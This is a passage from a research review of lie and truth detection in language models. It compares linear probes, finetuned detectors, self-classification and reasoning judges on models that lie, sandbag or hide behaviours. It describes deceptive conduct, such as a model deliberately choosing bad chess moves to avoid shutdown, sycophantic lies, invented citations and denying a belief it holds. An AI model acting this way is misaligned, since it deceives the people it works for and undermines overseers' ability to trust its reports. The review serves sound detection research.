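| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 0.753 / 0.722 | 0.701 / 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.809 / 0.864 | 0.815 / 0.853 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SQuAD | 0.710 / 0.769 | 0.715 / 0.805 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0.775 / 0.728 | 0.705 / 0.768 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.867 / 0.868 | 0.787 / 0.879 |
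| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.781 / 0.745 | 0.683 / 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.760 / 0.727 | 0.767 / 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.856 / 0.865 | 0.832 / 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SQuAD | 0.736 / 0.741 | 0.667 / 0.753 |

Semantic entropy improved in all nine cases, while the probe improved in five and got worse in four. The probe got worse on Natural Questions in all three models, and also with two variants of LoRA. The SQuAD results are noisier because the models got fewer than 10% of those questions wrong.

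Hu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains in semantic entropy's performance to more uniform answers. Finetuned models give short answers of similar length, so differences between samples are more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact. To test this, the researchers prompted the original Llama model with examples of short answers. On SQuAD, answer lengths became more uniform and semantic entropy's score rose from 0.715 to 0.767. On Natural Questions, lengths became more varied and the score got slightly worse. This supports the explanation, although length is only a rough measure of how varied answers are.

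Full finetuning also improved semantic entropy in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.14, but the researchers did not fit probes to the fully finetuned models. They also trained and tested on the same kind of question each time, so the weaker probes are not evidence of distortion on unfamiliar data. The results show that finetuning can make correctness harder for a linear probe to detect, even with fresh labels. But when Liu and colleagues finetuned a model to judge answers, their old probe became more accurate without refitting, so the purpose of the finetuning may matter as much as the amount.

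### Which conditions hold for truth detection

Kumar and colleagues' theory favours a probe over finetuning when the frozen features are good. The features largely are good for simple factual statements, which linear probes can classify very accurately. This is less certain for open-ended exam answers, where Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA detector with an added question transferred between question formats better than their frozen probe. That probe used only the last layer, so its features may have been too poor for the theory to favour it.

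The probe's advantage also depends on whether the training data determine every weight in the head. The example with two numbers had only one feature, so one training example was enough to find v. Azizian and colleagues' activations had 3,584 entries. If the activations for trivia questions vary little along the directions that separate right from wrong mathematics, trivia labels cannot determine the probe's weights in those directions. Their transfer results suggest that training data from one subject often fail to determine the weights needed for a distant one. Both methods may then do badly, and the theory no longer guarantees that the probe will do better.

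Many finetuned truth detectors do not start with a random head. Liu and colleagues trained their model to write "correct" or "wrong", and Kapoor and colleagues' best detector chose between two labelled options. Both used the model's existing output layer, which carries some information about the verdict even before finetuning. A better starting head should cause less distortion, which may help explain why finetuning beat the probe on their unseen tasks.

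It is also unclear which shifts are large enough to expose distortion. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA detector kept its lead over the linear probe on new medical questions, but like the training questions, these called for long answers full of entities. Larger shifts, such as testing a lie detector on a kind of lie absent from its training, are more likely to expose distortion.

None of these truth-detection studies measured whether finetuning changes activations more for familiar questions than for unfamiliar ones, and none started finetuning from a fitted probe. Obeso and colleagues' detectors would suit such a test. Their linear and LoRA probes have the same kind of head on the same layer, so LoRA training could start with the fitted linear probe as its head.

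## Detecting lies with probes, prompts and finetuned detectors

A lie detector has to flag statements that a model believes to be false and ignore honest mistakes. Researchers have tried probes, finetuned detectors, and self-classification, which means asking the model questions such as "Did you lie?". Finetuned detectors worked very well on kinds of lie that appeared in their training data and much less well on other kinds, where asking a larger model often worked better. Probes gave mixed results on censored models and fell close to chance accuracy on some models trained to lie. It's still unclear which method is best, because neither the main study of finetuned lie detectors nor the main study of probes tested the other method.

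### Finetuned detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Lie detectors often learn from lies that a person or another model wrote, and these may differ from the lies a model produces itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to avoid this problem by training on models' own lies. The study comes from Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The researchers collected the lies in four steps:

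1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example with an instruction to protect a client's reputation.
3. Keep answers that contradict the recorded belief, and ask "Are you sure?" to see whether the model stands by them.
4. Have GPT-5 review these candidates with full information about the correct answer, and remove borderline cases.

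This gave about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in 12 settings. The table describes the main kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | A model acting as a family's representative denies a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked neutrally |
| Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | A model picks a bad chess move after reading that a high rating will lead to its shutdown |
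| Unfaithful explanation | A model picks a wrong option because a star marks it, then gives a different reason |
| Role-play | A model acting as a drug company's spokesperson blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination |
| Sycophancy | A model drops a belief it had stated in order to agree with the user |

How often models lied depended more on the setting than on model size. Sandbagging prompts produced lies more than 76% of the time in every model, while sycophancy prompts did so less than about 32% of the time. Larger models generally lied less, but GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7% of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%.

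Before training any detector, Hopkins and colleagues tested how well models could recognise lies with prompting alone. Qwen3-235B did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were close to chance.

Models did better when the prompt presented the conversation as another AI's and asked whether that AI had lied, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character when questioned directly. But the simplest third-person prompt also let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100, whereas the simplest "Did you lie?" prompt allowed only a single letter. The switch to third person may therefore explain only part of the difference.

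The researchers finetuned the Gemma-3 models, which had the most room to improve. They used LoRA at rank 16 to train a model to answer A for a lie and B for the truth. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. They trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on the other half.

Finetuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. If those also started at about 0.60, they improved by 0.10 to 0.15, or 29–43% of the gain on familiar lies. Some prompts scored as high as 0.80 on some kinds of lie without any training, and Hopkins and colleagues conclude that finetuning barely beat prompting on unfamiliar lies. Larger models given only a prompt often did better. However, Qwen3-235B was recognising its own lies, so part of its lead over the Gemma detectors may come from those lies being easier to spot.

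More training did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps (400 examples). Training on several kinds of lie did not help either. This is surprising because variety had helped P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues' finetuned predictor of correct answers, on new tasks.

How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on false claims of inability in a task with ASCII text also caught deliberately bad chess moves, which also feign low ability. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Each detector seems to have learned what lies look like in particular settings, more than any feature that all lies share.

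Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons for this, which they did not test:

- **The model may not have the information.** If a star influences the choice of answer but the process that writes the explanation has no access to that influence, the model cannot report it. Training it to answer "Yes, I lied" then teaches it to recognise the setting.
- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure of an answer may simply follow the user's wording, without any plan to mislead.
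- **The context may change the belief.** A model playing a spokesperson may treat the company's story as true while it is in that role, in which case the label "lie" is wrong.

The labels give some support to the last two explanations. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels, and 46% in the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples they both labelled, but on only seven of ten unfaithful explanations. These samples are small, but they suggest that some kinds of lie are much harder to label than others. Wrong labels would lower the scores on unfamiliar kinds of lie, although the score on familiar kinds still reached 0.95.

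Finetuning may also have distorted the model's features, as it does in image models, but the researchers did not examine activations. They did not try full finetuning or test probes either. They suggest that detectors based on activations might do better, but expect them to have trouble with new kinds of lies too.

### Self-classification and probes on censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compared self-classification with linear probes on two Qwen3 models. The models' Chinese developer had trained them to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Most test models for lie detection, by contrast, are trained to lie for an experiment.

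The models sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they had the facts. Finetuning the smaller model to be honest about unrelated subjects gave stronger evidence. Over ten attempts at each question, the finetuned model mentioned 73% of the relevant facts, compared with 26% for the original. The finetuning data did not cover the censored topics, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

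The test used 90 questions on 12 topics. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that does not censor these topics, supplied more than 1,500 reference facts, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Gemini also graded the Qwen models' answers. An answer counted as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts. The researchers excluded answers that met neither definition, but got similar results with looser and stricter definitions.

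In this test, the label "untruthful" covers answers that avoid the question as well as lies, so an untruthful answer may contain no false statement.

The researchers compared five detectors with an upper bound:

- **Classification.** The model reads the question and its answer as if another model had written them, and judges whether the answer is "factually accurate, unbiased, and not evasive".
- **Confession.** After the answer, the user asks the model whether it made any inaccurate or biased statements.
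- **Classification and confession after honesty finetuning.** A finetuned copy of the model judges the original model's answers in the same two ways.
- **Linear probe.** A logistic regression probe reads the censored model's activations.
- **Upper bound.** GPT-4.1 mini judges the answers with the classification prompt.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers a detector flags and the share of truthful answers it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. The figures in brackets are the shares of untruthful and truthful answers flagged.

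| Detector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (upper bound) | 91.8% (89.8 / 6.1) | 96.3% (99.1 / 6.5) |
| Classification | 86.3% (80.9 / 8.3) | 83.2% (95.5 / 29.0) |
| Confession | 75.3% (77.6 / 27.0) | 34.4% (20.5 / 51.6) |
| Classification after honesty finetuning | 79.8% (84.3 / 24.8) | 85.8% (94.3 / 22.6) |
| Confession after honesty finetuning | 61.1% (77.3 / 55.1) | 63.1% (76.1 / 50.0) |
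| Linear probe | 71.3% (85.7 / 43.0) | 82.7% (68.7 / 3.2) |

Classification worked well even though the same model had written the untruthful answers. It recovered 87% of the gap between guessing and GPT-4.1 mini's performance on the larger model and 72% on the smaller one. The probe recovered 51% on the larger model and 71% on the smaller one.

The classification prompt had two advantages. Unlike the confession question, it covered evasion, which the labels also counted. It also moved the answer into a new conversation, where the model may have been less likely to defend it. On the smaller model, confession did worse than chance because the model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

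The upper bound may be slightly generous, since GPT-4.1 mini had also supplied the facts used to grade the answers.

### Honesty finetuning as a way to detect lies

Honesty finetuning trains a model to answer honestly in general, rather than to classify labelled lies. In one dataset that Casademunt and colleagues used, a model answers a user, sometimes deceptively. The user then asks "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?", and the model is trained to reply truthfully. The researchers trained with LoRA at rank 32 on up to 5,000 such examples, and used development questions to choose the best dataset for each model and prompt.

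This made classification worse on the larger model. It flagged 84.3% of untruthful answers, up from 80.9%, but also flagged three times as many truthful ones. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the training makes models confess more often whether or not they have misled anyone.

Balanced accuracy on the smaller model rose by 2.6 points, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. The percentages of truthful answers flagged are consistent with the model having given only 31 truthful answers. If so, classification wrongly flagged nine of them before honesty finetuning and seven afterwards, so two answers account for the whole gain.

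Casademunt and colleagues did not finetune a model on labelled political answers, leaving that experiment to future work. Their results therefore don't show how well such a model would do, or how much of finetuning's advantage a probe recovers.

### How the censorship probe worked

The probe was trained on 306 pairs of conversations, none of which covered censored topics. In each pair, the assistant made the same true statement in both conversations, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. Since only the instruction differed, the probe learned to recognise its effect.

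Casademunt and colleagues see the probe's success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. That is plausible, but the probe could also respond to something else that censored answers share with answers given under an instruction to be inaccurate.

The probe's results on other tests were weaker. The table gives its AUROC.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
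|---|---|---|
| Lies told in role-play | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| True and false TruthfulQA answers | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| Answers to ten political development questions | 0.553 | 0.555 |

The researchers tried ten wordings of the instructions and every layer of the model, and chose among them using these tests. The political questions therefore had a small influence on the probe's design, although none appeared in its training data.

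The smaller model's low score on the development questions is hard to reconcile with its balanced accuracy of 82.7% on the main test. There it flagged 68.7% of untruthful answers and 3.2% of truthful ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.66. Both scores are uncertain, because the development score comes from ten questions and the main test included very few truthful answers.

The probe has a different problem on the larger model, where it flags many truthful answers. When Casademunt and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, it flagged 43% of truthful answers about censored topics. A different threshold might therefore improve its balanced accuracy, but choosing one would require labelled answers about those topics.

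### Self-classification on other dishonest models

An earlier Anthropic study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Rowan Wang and others, November 2025), also found self-classification effective. It covers 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*. A summary of the research, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 for self-classification. Models trained to lie could still identify their lies when asked separately.

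Honesty finetuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% in that study, but the results on censored models show that it does not necessarily make a model better at detecting lies. Probes did less well, and Cooney and colleagues note that the kind trained on contrasting instructions performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

Self-classification was much less successful in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Nineteen teams built detectors for three model families with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including LoRA versions trained to lie in particular styles. EleutherAI took part, and its *Aletheia retrospective* reports the scores of the organisers' baseline detectors. Self-classification had an average AUROC of 0.513, compared with 0.644 for the best of three probes and 0.758 for a prompted judge with 9 billion parameters.

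The judge's average combines very different scores on the two test datasets. It scored about 0.96 on one, which contained many claims it could check from its own knowledge, and 0.56 on the other. The probes' scores also varied greatly between models. One probe scored 0.989 on Qwen's answers and 0.479 on Nemotron's answers from the same dataset.

EleutherAI did much better by dividing the judge's work into steps. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then listed the reply's claims, and finally decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926. Adding self-classification in a third-person prompt and, in some cases, a linear probe raised the average to 0.945, even though the baseline versions of both were poor detectors on their own.

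Another team overtook them on the last day with an AUROC of about 0.97, using a LoRA finetuned detector and extensive prompting. A finetuned detector can therefore do very well on the lies in a contest. But teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and see its score on the validation data, which gave them many chances to adapt to those particular lies. The organisers kept back other data for the final ranking, and results on that data would be a better measure of how well the detectors handle unfamiliar lies.

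Probes can also rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. All five linear probes that EleutherAI tested on unfamiliar data did this on at least one dataset.

### Why researchers have to check what a model believes

Many tests of lie detectors use models trained to say false things, often called model organisms. Such a model is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model finetuned to say that the sky is green. There are at least three possible results:

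- The model still believes that the sky is blue, so it is lying.
- The model has come to believe that the sky is green, so it is making an honest mistake.
- The model has learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief about the sky involved.

A perfect lie detector would flag only the first model. If the researchers label all three as liars, they will count the detector's correct decisions on the other two as failures. With those labels, a detector that responds only to traces of the training could get a high score without detecting lies.

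Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence of the necessary beliefs in most of them. The creators of three families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The creators of one set of sandbagging models wrote that those models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging.

Many of the older models are also based on Llama-3.3-70B, which reports poorly on its own behaviour. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of their work, the ordinary version of this model confessed to behaviour it had never been trained to show 17–27% of the time, across three sets of questions about hidden goals and similar subjects. On one set, with 40 questions per behaviour, it falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A detector that relies on this model's confessions would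 raise many false alarms.

Wrong answer keys can cause the same confusion. One test treats a model as lying when it answers a dangerous science question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in a harmful one. An automated check disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

Checking what a model believes is difficult because it amounts to detecting lies by another method. Researchers can test detectors only on models whose beliefs they can somehow reveal, so their tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. This problem also affects self-classification, in which researchers ask a model follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?". Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many problems with testing probes apply to these questions too.

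### Training models whose beliefs appear in their reasoning

To make the beliefs easier to check, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. They started from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B and taught them seven hidden behaviours. For example, some models invent citations in answers about AI safety, and others deliberately answer mathematics questions incorrectly when the questions are in English.

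The researchers first gave the original model a system prompt that described the behaviour and collected its answers to about 2,000 questions, along with ordinary trivia. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then removed the system prompt and finetuned the model on the corrected answers so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

One model learned to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked for the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, then replied that it had no such information. It used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French.

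The translation matters because the training also covered the reasoning, so the model could have learned to write "the user is female" there as a reflex, just as it could have learned to deny it in the reply. Using the belief in a new task is better evidence that the model holds it.

On new tasks of this kind, the models trained to assume a gender did so 60% of the time when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. They could often answer acceptably without using the belief, so scores below 100% are not necessarily failures. An older model trained to believe that the user was female assumed that the user was male 23% of the time. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the models that sandbagged in mathematics reasoned about doing so.

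These checks covered only two groups of behaviours, which account for six of the 13 models. For the other seven, the evidence of belief comes mainly from their reasoning.

### How far the probes fell

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The Apollo probe** learns from true statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive, and averages its scores over the tokens of the reply. It follows a 2025 method by Goldowsky-Dill and others.
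- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to a question about whether it lied. The researchers trained it on lies that models had told under instruction, including some they denied afterwards.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and applies logistic regression to the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
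- **The reasoning judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of at least 8 counts as a lie.

The search for the best settings included small neural networks as well as linear probes, so the two probes may not always have been linear. The researchers trained the first three detectors separately for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of Alpaca answers.

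The first experiment tested lies told under instruction. It used only TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, including role-play, pressure and direct orders. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

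The detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median scores for the three that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: lies under instruction | Balanced accuracy: models trained to lie | AUROC: lies under instruction | AUROC: models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
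| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing in balanced accuracy, but it kept 61% of its advantage in AUROC, so much of the fall in balanced accuracy must come from the threshold. The threshold must also explain much of the Did-You-Lie probe's clear lead over the Apollo probe in balanced accuracy, since the two probes had the same AUROC.

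Small differences in how the threshold is calculated can also change results on the original tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the threshold from single tokens instead of whole answers, and that correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. Casademunt and colleagues, who built their own version of the probe, report 86.7%.

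A further experiment helps explain why the detectors failed on the trained models. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model, without finetuning it, the instructions about a user's gender that they had used to create the training data. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and 0.51, so training a model to lie cannot be the only reason they failed on this behaviour. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the instructions alone, so finetuning probably caused its decline on the trained versions.

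Neither training the Apollo probe on more varied data nor rewording the Did-You-Lie question improved typical scores on lies told under instruction. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors could still be useful alongside other methods of investigating a model, and suggest training them on many different dishonest models or combining activations from several layers.

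### Why the reasoning judge scored so well

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far above either probe, but the test was biased in its favour. The researchers had trained these models to state the hidden belief in their reasoning, then removed any answer whose reasoning did not clearly show it. The judge read that same reasoning, so the filter removed the lies it would be likely to miss.

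The judge relied heavily on the model's written reasoning to detect lies under instruction. It scored at least 0.90 on most models that write out their reasoning, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which do not. Every other detector scored at least 0.70 on those four models. Without the reasoning, the judge could identify a wrong answer but had little evidence of whether the model knew it was wrong.

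The researchers also did not ask the models to hide their lies from a judge that reads their reasoning. A model that could hide them might be much harder for this judge to catch. The 0.82 therefore applies to lies that a model openly describes in its reasoning, and is little guide to how well the judge would detect other lies.

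## What probes pick up besides truth

A detector can do well on a test by using something that accompanies truth in the data. For example, models make more errors on hard questions than on easy ones, and they tend to make true statements when told to be honest. To interpret a high score, we need to know how well such cues predict truth on their own. Some cues also reverse between datasets, so a probe with a perfect score on one set of statements can rank false statements above true ones in another.

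### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two limits. The floor is the best score that a simple description of the input allows, such as the words it contains. The ceiling is the best score possible from everything the model received. The headroom is the difference between them, and Garg rates a probe by the share of the headroom it recovers:

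share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The formula resembles the one for the gap recovered, but uses the ceiling in place of the finetuned detector. A probe could match a finetuned detector and still leave most of the headroom unused.

Garg first applied the measure to small models that estimate an effect from several simulated studies, because both limits have exact values there. A probe predicted how precise the combined studies were. Its score was R², the share of the variation that it explained. When the data changed, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the model now represented the quantity less well. But the new data also revealed less about it. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share recovered hardly changed:

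- before: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 78%
- after: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 82%

A probe's score can fall after a distribution shift because the new data contain less information, even if the model uses that information equally well.

Garg then re-examined Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. As a baseline, Garg trained classifiers on each statement's n-grams (short runs of words or letters), without using a language model. On nine of the eleven datasets, these classifiers were 45% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives about 50%. On the other two, whose statements say that one number is larger or smaller than another, they were 99% and 97% accurate. A classifier can probably compare the numbers by adding up a weight for each n-gram. In a "larger than" statement, "ninety" would count towards true and "than ninety" towards false. A probe's high accuracy within those two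 datasets is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a cue that helps in one dataset often doesn't help in another. The table gives the accuracy of predictions from wording alone and of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes on two Llama-2 models.

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
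| Both number datasets | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling for such statements and sets it at 100%, which can only lower the share of headroom recovered. Even so, the probe trained on numbers recovers (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the headroom on translations.

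In the last row, wording scores 0% because the cue reverses. A larger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 7%, so it had apparently learned which number was larger instead of whether the statement was true. Training on both datasets removes this cue, which helps explain the good transfer in the first row.

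An n-gram classifier has no general knowledge, so it is a weak baseline. Kapoor and colleagues used a stronger one on exam questions, sentence embeddings from another model, and it predicted correct answers about as well as their probe did. Garg also found that wording alone could account for some other published results. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored 94–98% on role-played conversations, and n-grams scored 92–98%.

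### Surface features that match a probe

Marks and Tegmark's templates give true and false statements almost the same wording. Answers that a model writes freely differ in length and format as well as truth, and some stop before reaching a conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much these differences can matter. The study's main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times.

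Kirin sampled four answers to each logic question and used a linear probe to choose one. On 39 test questions with both right and wrong answers among the four, the probe chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A second selector chose a right one 35 times without access to activations, using only simple features such as the answer's length, whether it contained a final-answer line and whether it had reached the token limit.

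The probe had little chance to do better, because 34 of the 39 groups included an answer with no readable conclusion. In 26 of those 34, avoiding that answer guaranteed a correct choice.

Kirin then sampled again until every question had four readable answers. On 32 questions with mixed results, choosing by the probe was correct 27 times and choosing by surface features 24 times, while random choice would be correct 20.7 times on average. The probe may have a real advantage, but a difference of three questions is too small to establish one.

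### How rewording affects truth probes

A probe can also lose accuracy when the wording of a statement changes but its meaning does not. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three question datasets. They altered the text in several ways:

- adding one to five typing errors;
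- inserting stray punctuation;
- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character;
- translating it into French or Spanish;
- negating it, which reverses the truth value, so they reversed the label too.

Each probe was trained and tested on text altered in the same way, so a low score means that the activations on that text separated true from false less well, not just that a probe trained on the original text failed to transfer.

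Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered text was for the model. They fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording. The table gives the slopes.

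| Method | Slope |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.43 |
| Neural network probe | −0.46 |
| P(True), from the model's own reply | −0.64 |

The two kinds of probe declined at almost the same rate, so a curved boundary did not help. P(True), Kadavath and colleagues' self-classification method, declined faster. Asking the model directly therefore does not avoid the problem, at least with this prompt and its six worked examples.

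The neural network's slope was much steeper on MMLU exam questions, at −1.76, and it stayed at least as steep when the test was limited to questions the model answered correctly. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a slope from one fully standardised predictor could not fall below −1, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods on the same model and data.

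Translation lowered AUROC without making the text more unusual by this measure. Negation did not worsen the performance of either kind of probe, although P(True) did get worse.

The study has no ceiling in Garg's sense. A typing error in a city's name can remove information that the model needs, and machine translation can change a statement's meaning. The researchers also chose the layer using the original wording and kept it for the altered text. These problems could account for some of the decline, so fragile representations may not explain all of it.

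### Negated statements

Doubts about what truth probes detect began with negated statements. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested supervised probes and Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They found that a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's could learn to judge affirmative statements but fail on the same statements with "not" added. They also gave conceptual reasons to doubt that such probes measure belief.

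An affirmative statement about which country a city is in is true whenever the city and country belong together. A probe trained on such statements can learn to detect matching names instead of truth. That probe would get negated statements wrong, labeling "Paris is not in France" true because the names match and "Paris is not in Egypt" false because they don't.

This is a fault of the training data, because Haller and colleagues' probes separated negated statements well when trained on such statements. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and others proposed a more detailed account, which Jayabahu summarises. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of two directions, one for truth in general and one that changes with negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions.

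### Different kinds of truth and lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how well probes transfer across a wider range of statements, covering five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

They did much worse on two other datasets, where they scored about 0.55:

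- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answered a science or mathematics question alone. It then answered again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular option. The answer counted as a lie if the model dropped its original choice to agree with the user.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt read "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement followed. A false statement is what the user asked for, so the researchers labelled it honest and labelled a true statement a lie.

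A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Much of this failure comes from the labels, from which the probe had learned to score false statements as honest. It therefore tended to rank false ordinary statements above true ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the datasets, it did about as well on each as the best separate probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on single datasets fail to find it. But one dataset has inverted labels, so the joint probe has to score false statements higher there and true statements higher in the others. A probe for literal truth cannot do this. The joint probe may instead detect something closer to whether a statement fits what the user expects.

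The researchers also removed the general directions from the activations and looked for others. The new directions worked for one kind of truth and performed close to chance on the rest. A model can therefore have both general and specific truth directions, and a probe trained on one dataset may use a mixture of them.

They predicted transfer by comparing the weights of two probes, w₁ and w₂, with

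w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the second probe had learned from that kind of data and was nearly always right. If the first probe's scores closely follow the second's, the first must do well too. The calculation also requires labelled examples of the new kind, so it cannot predict how a probe will do on lies that nobody has collected yet.

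### When two labels always agree in training

Matching names and inverted labels are examples of the same problem. If two properties have the same value in every training example, the labels cannot show which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, where the model should answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely, the bit and the prescribed answer are equal on every ally prompt.

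Such a probe can fail even when the truth is easy to detect. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is the secret bit and the second is twice the prescribed answer.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

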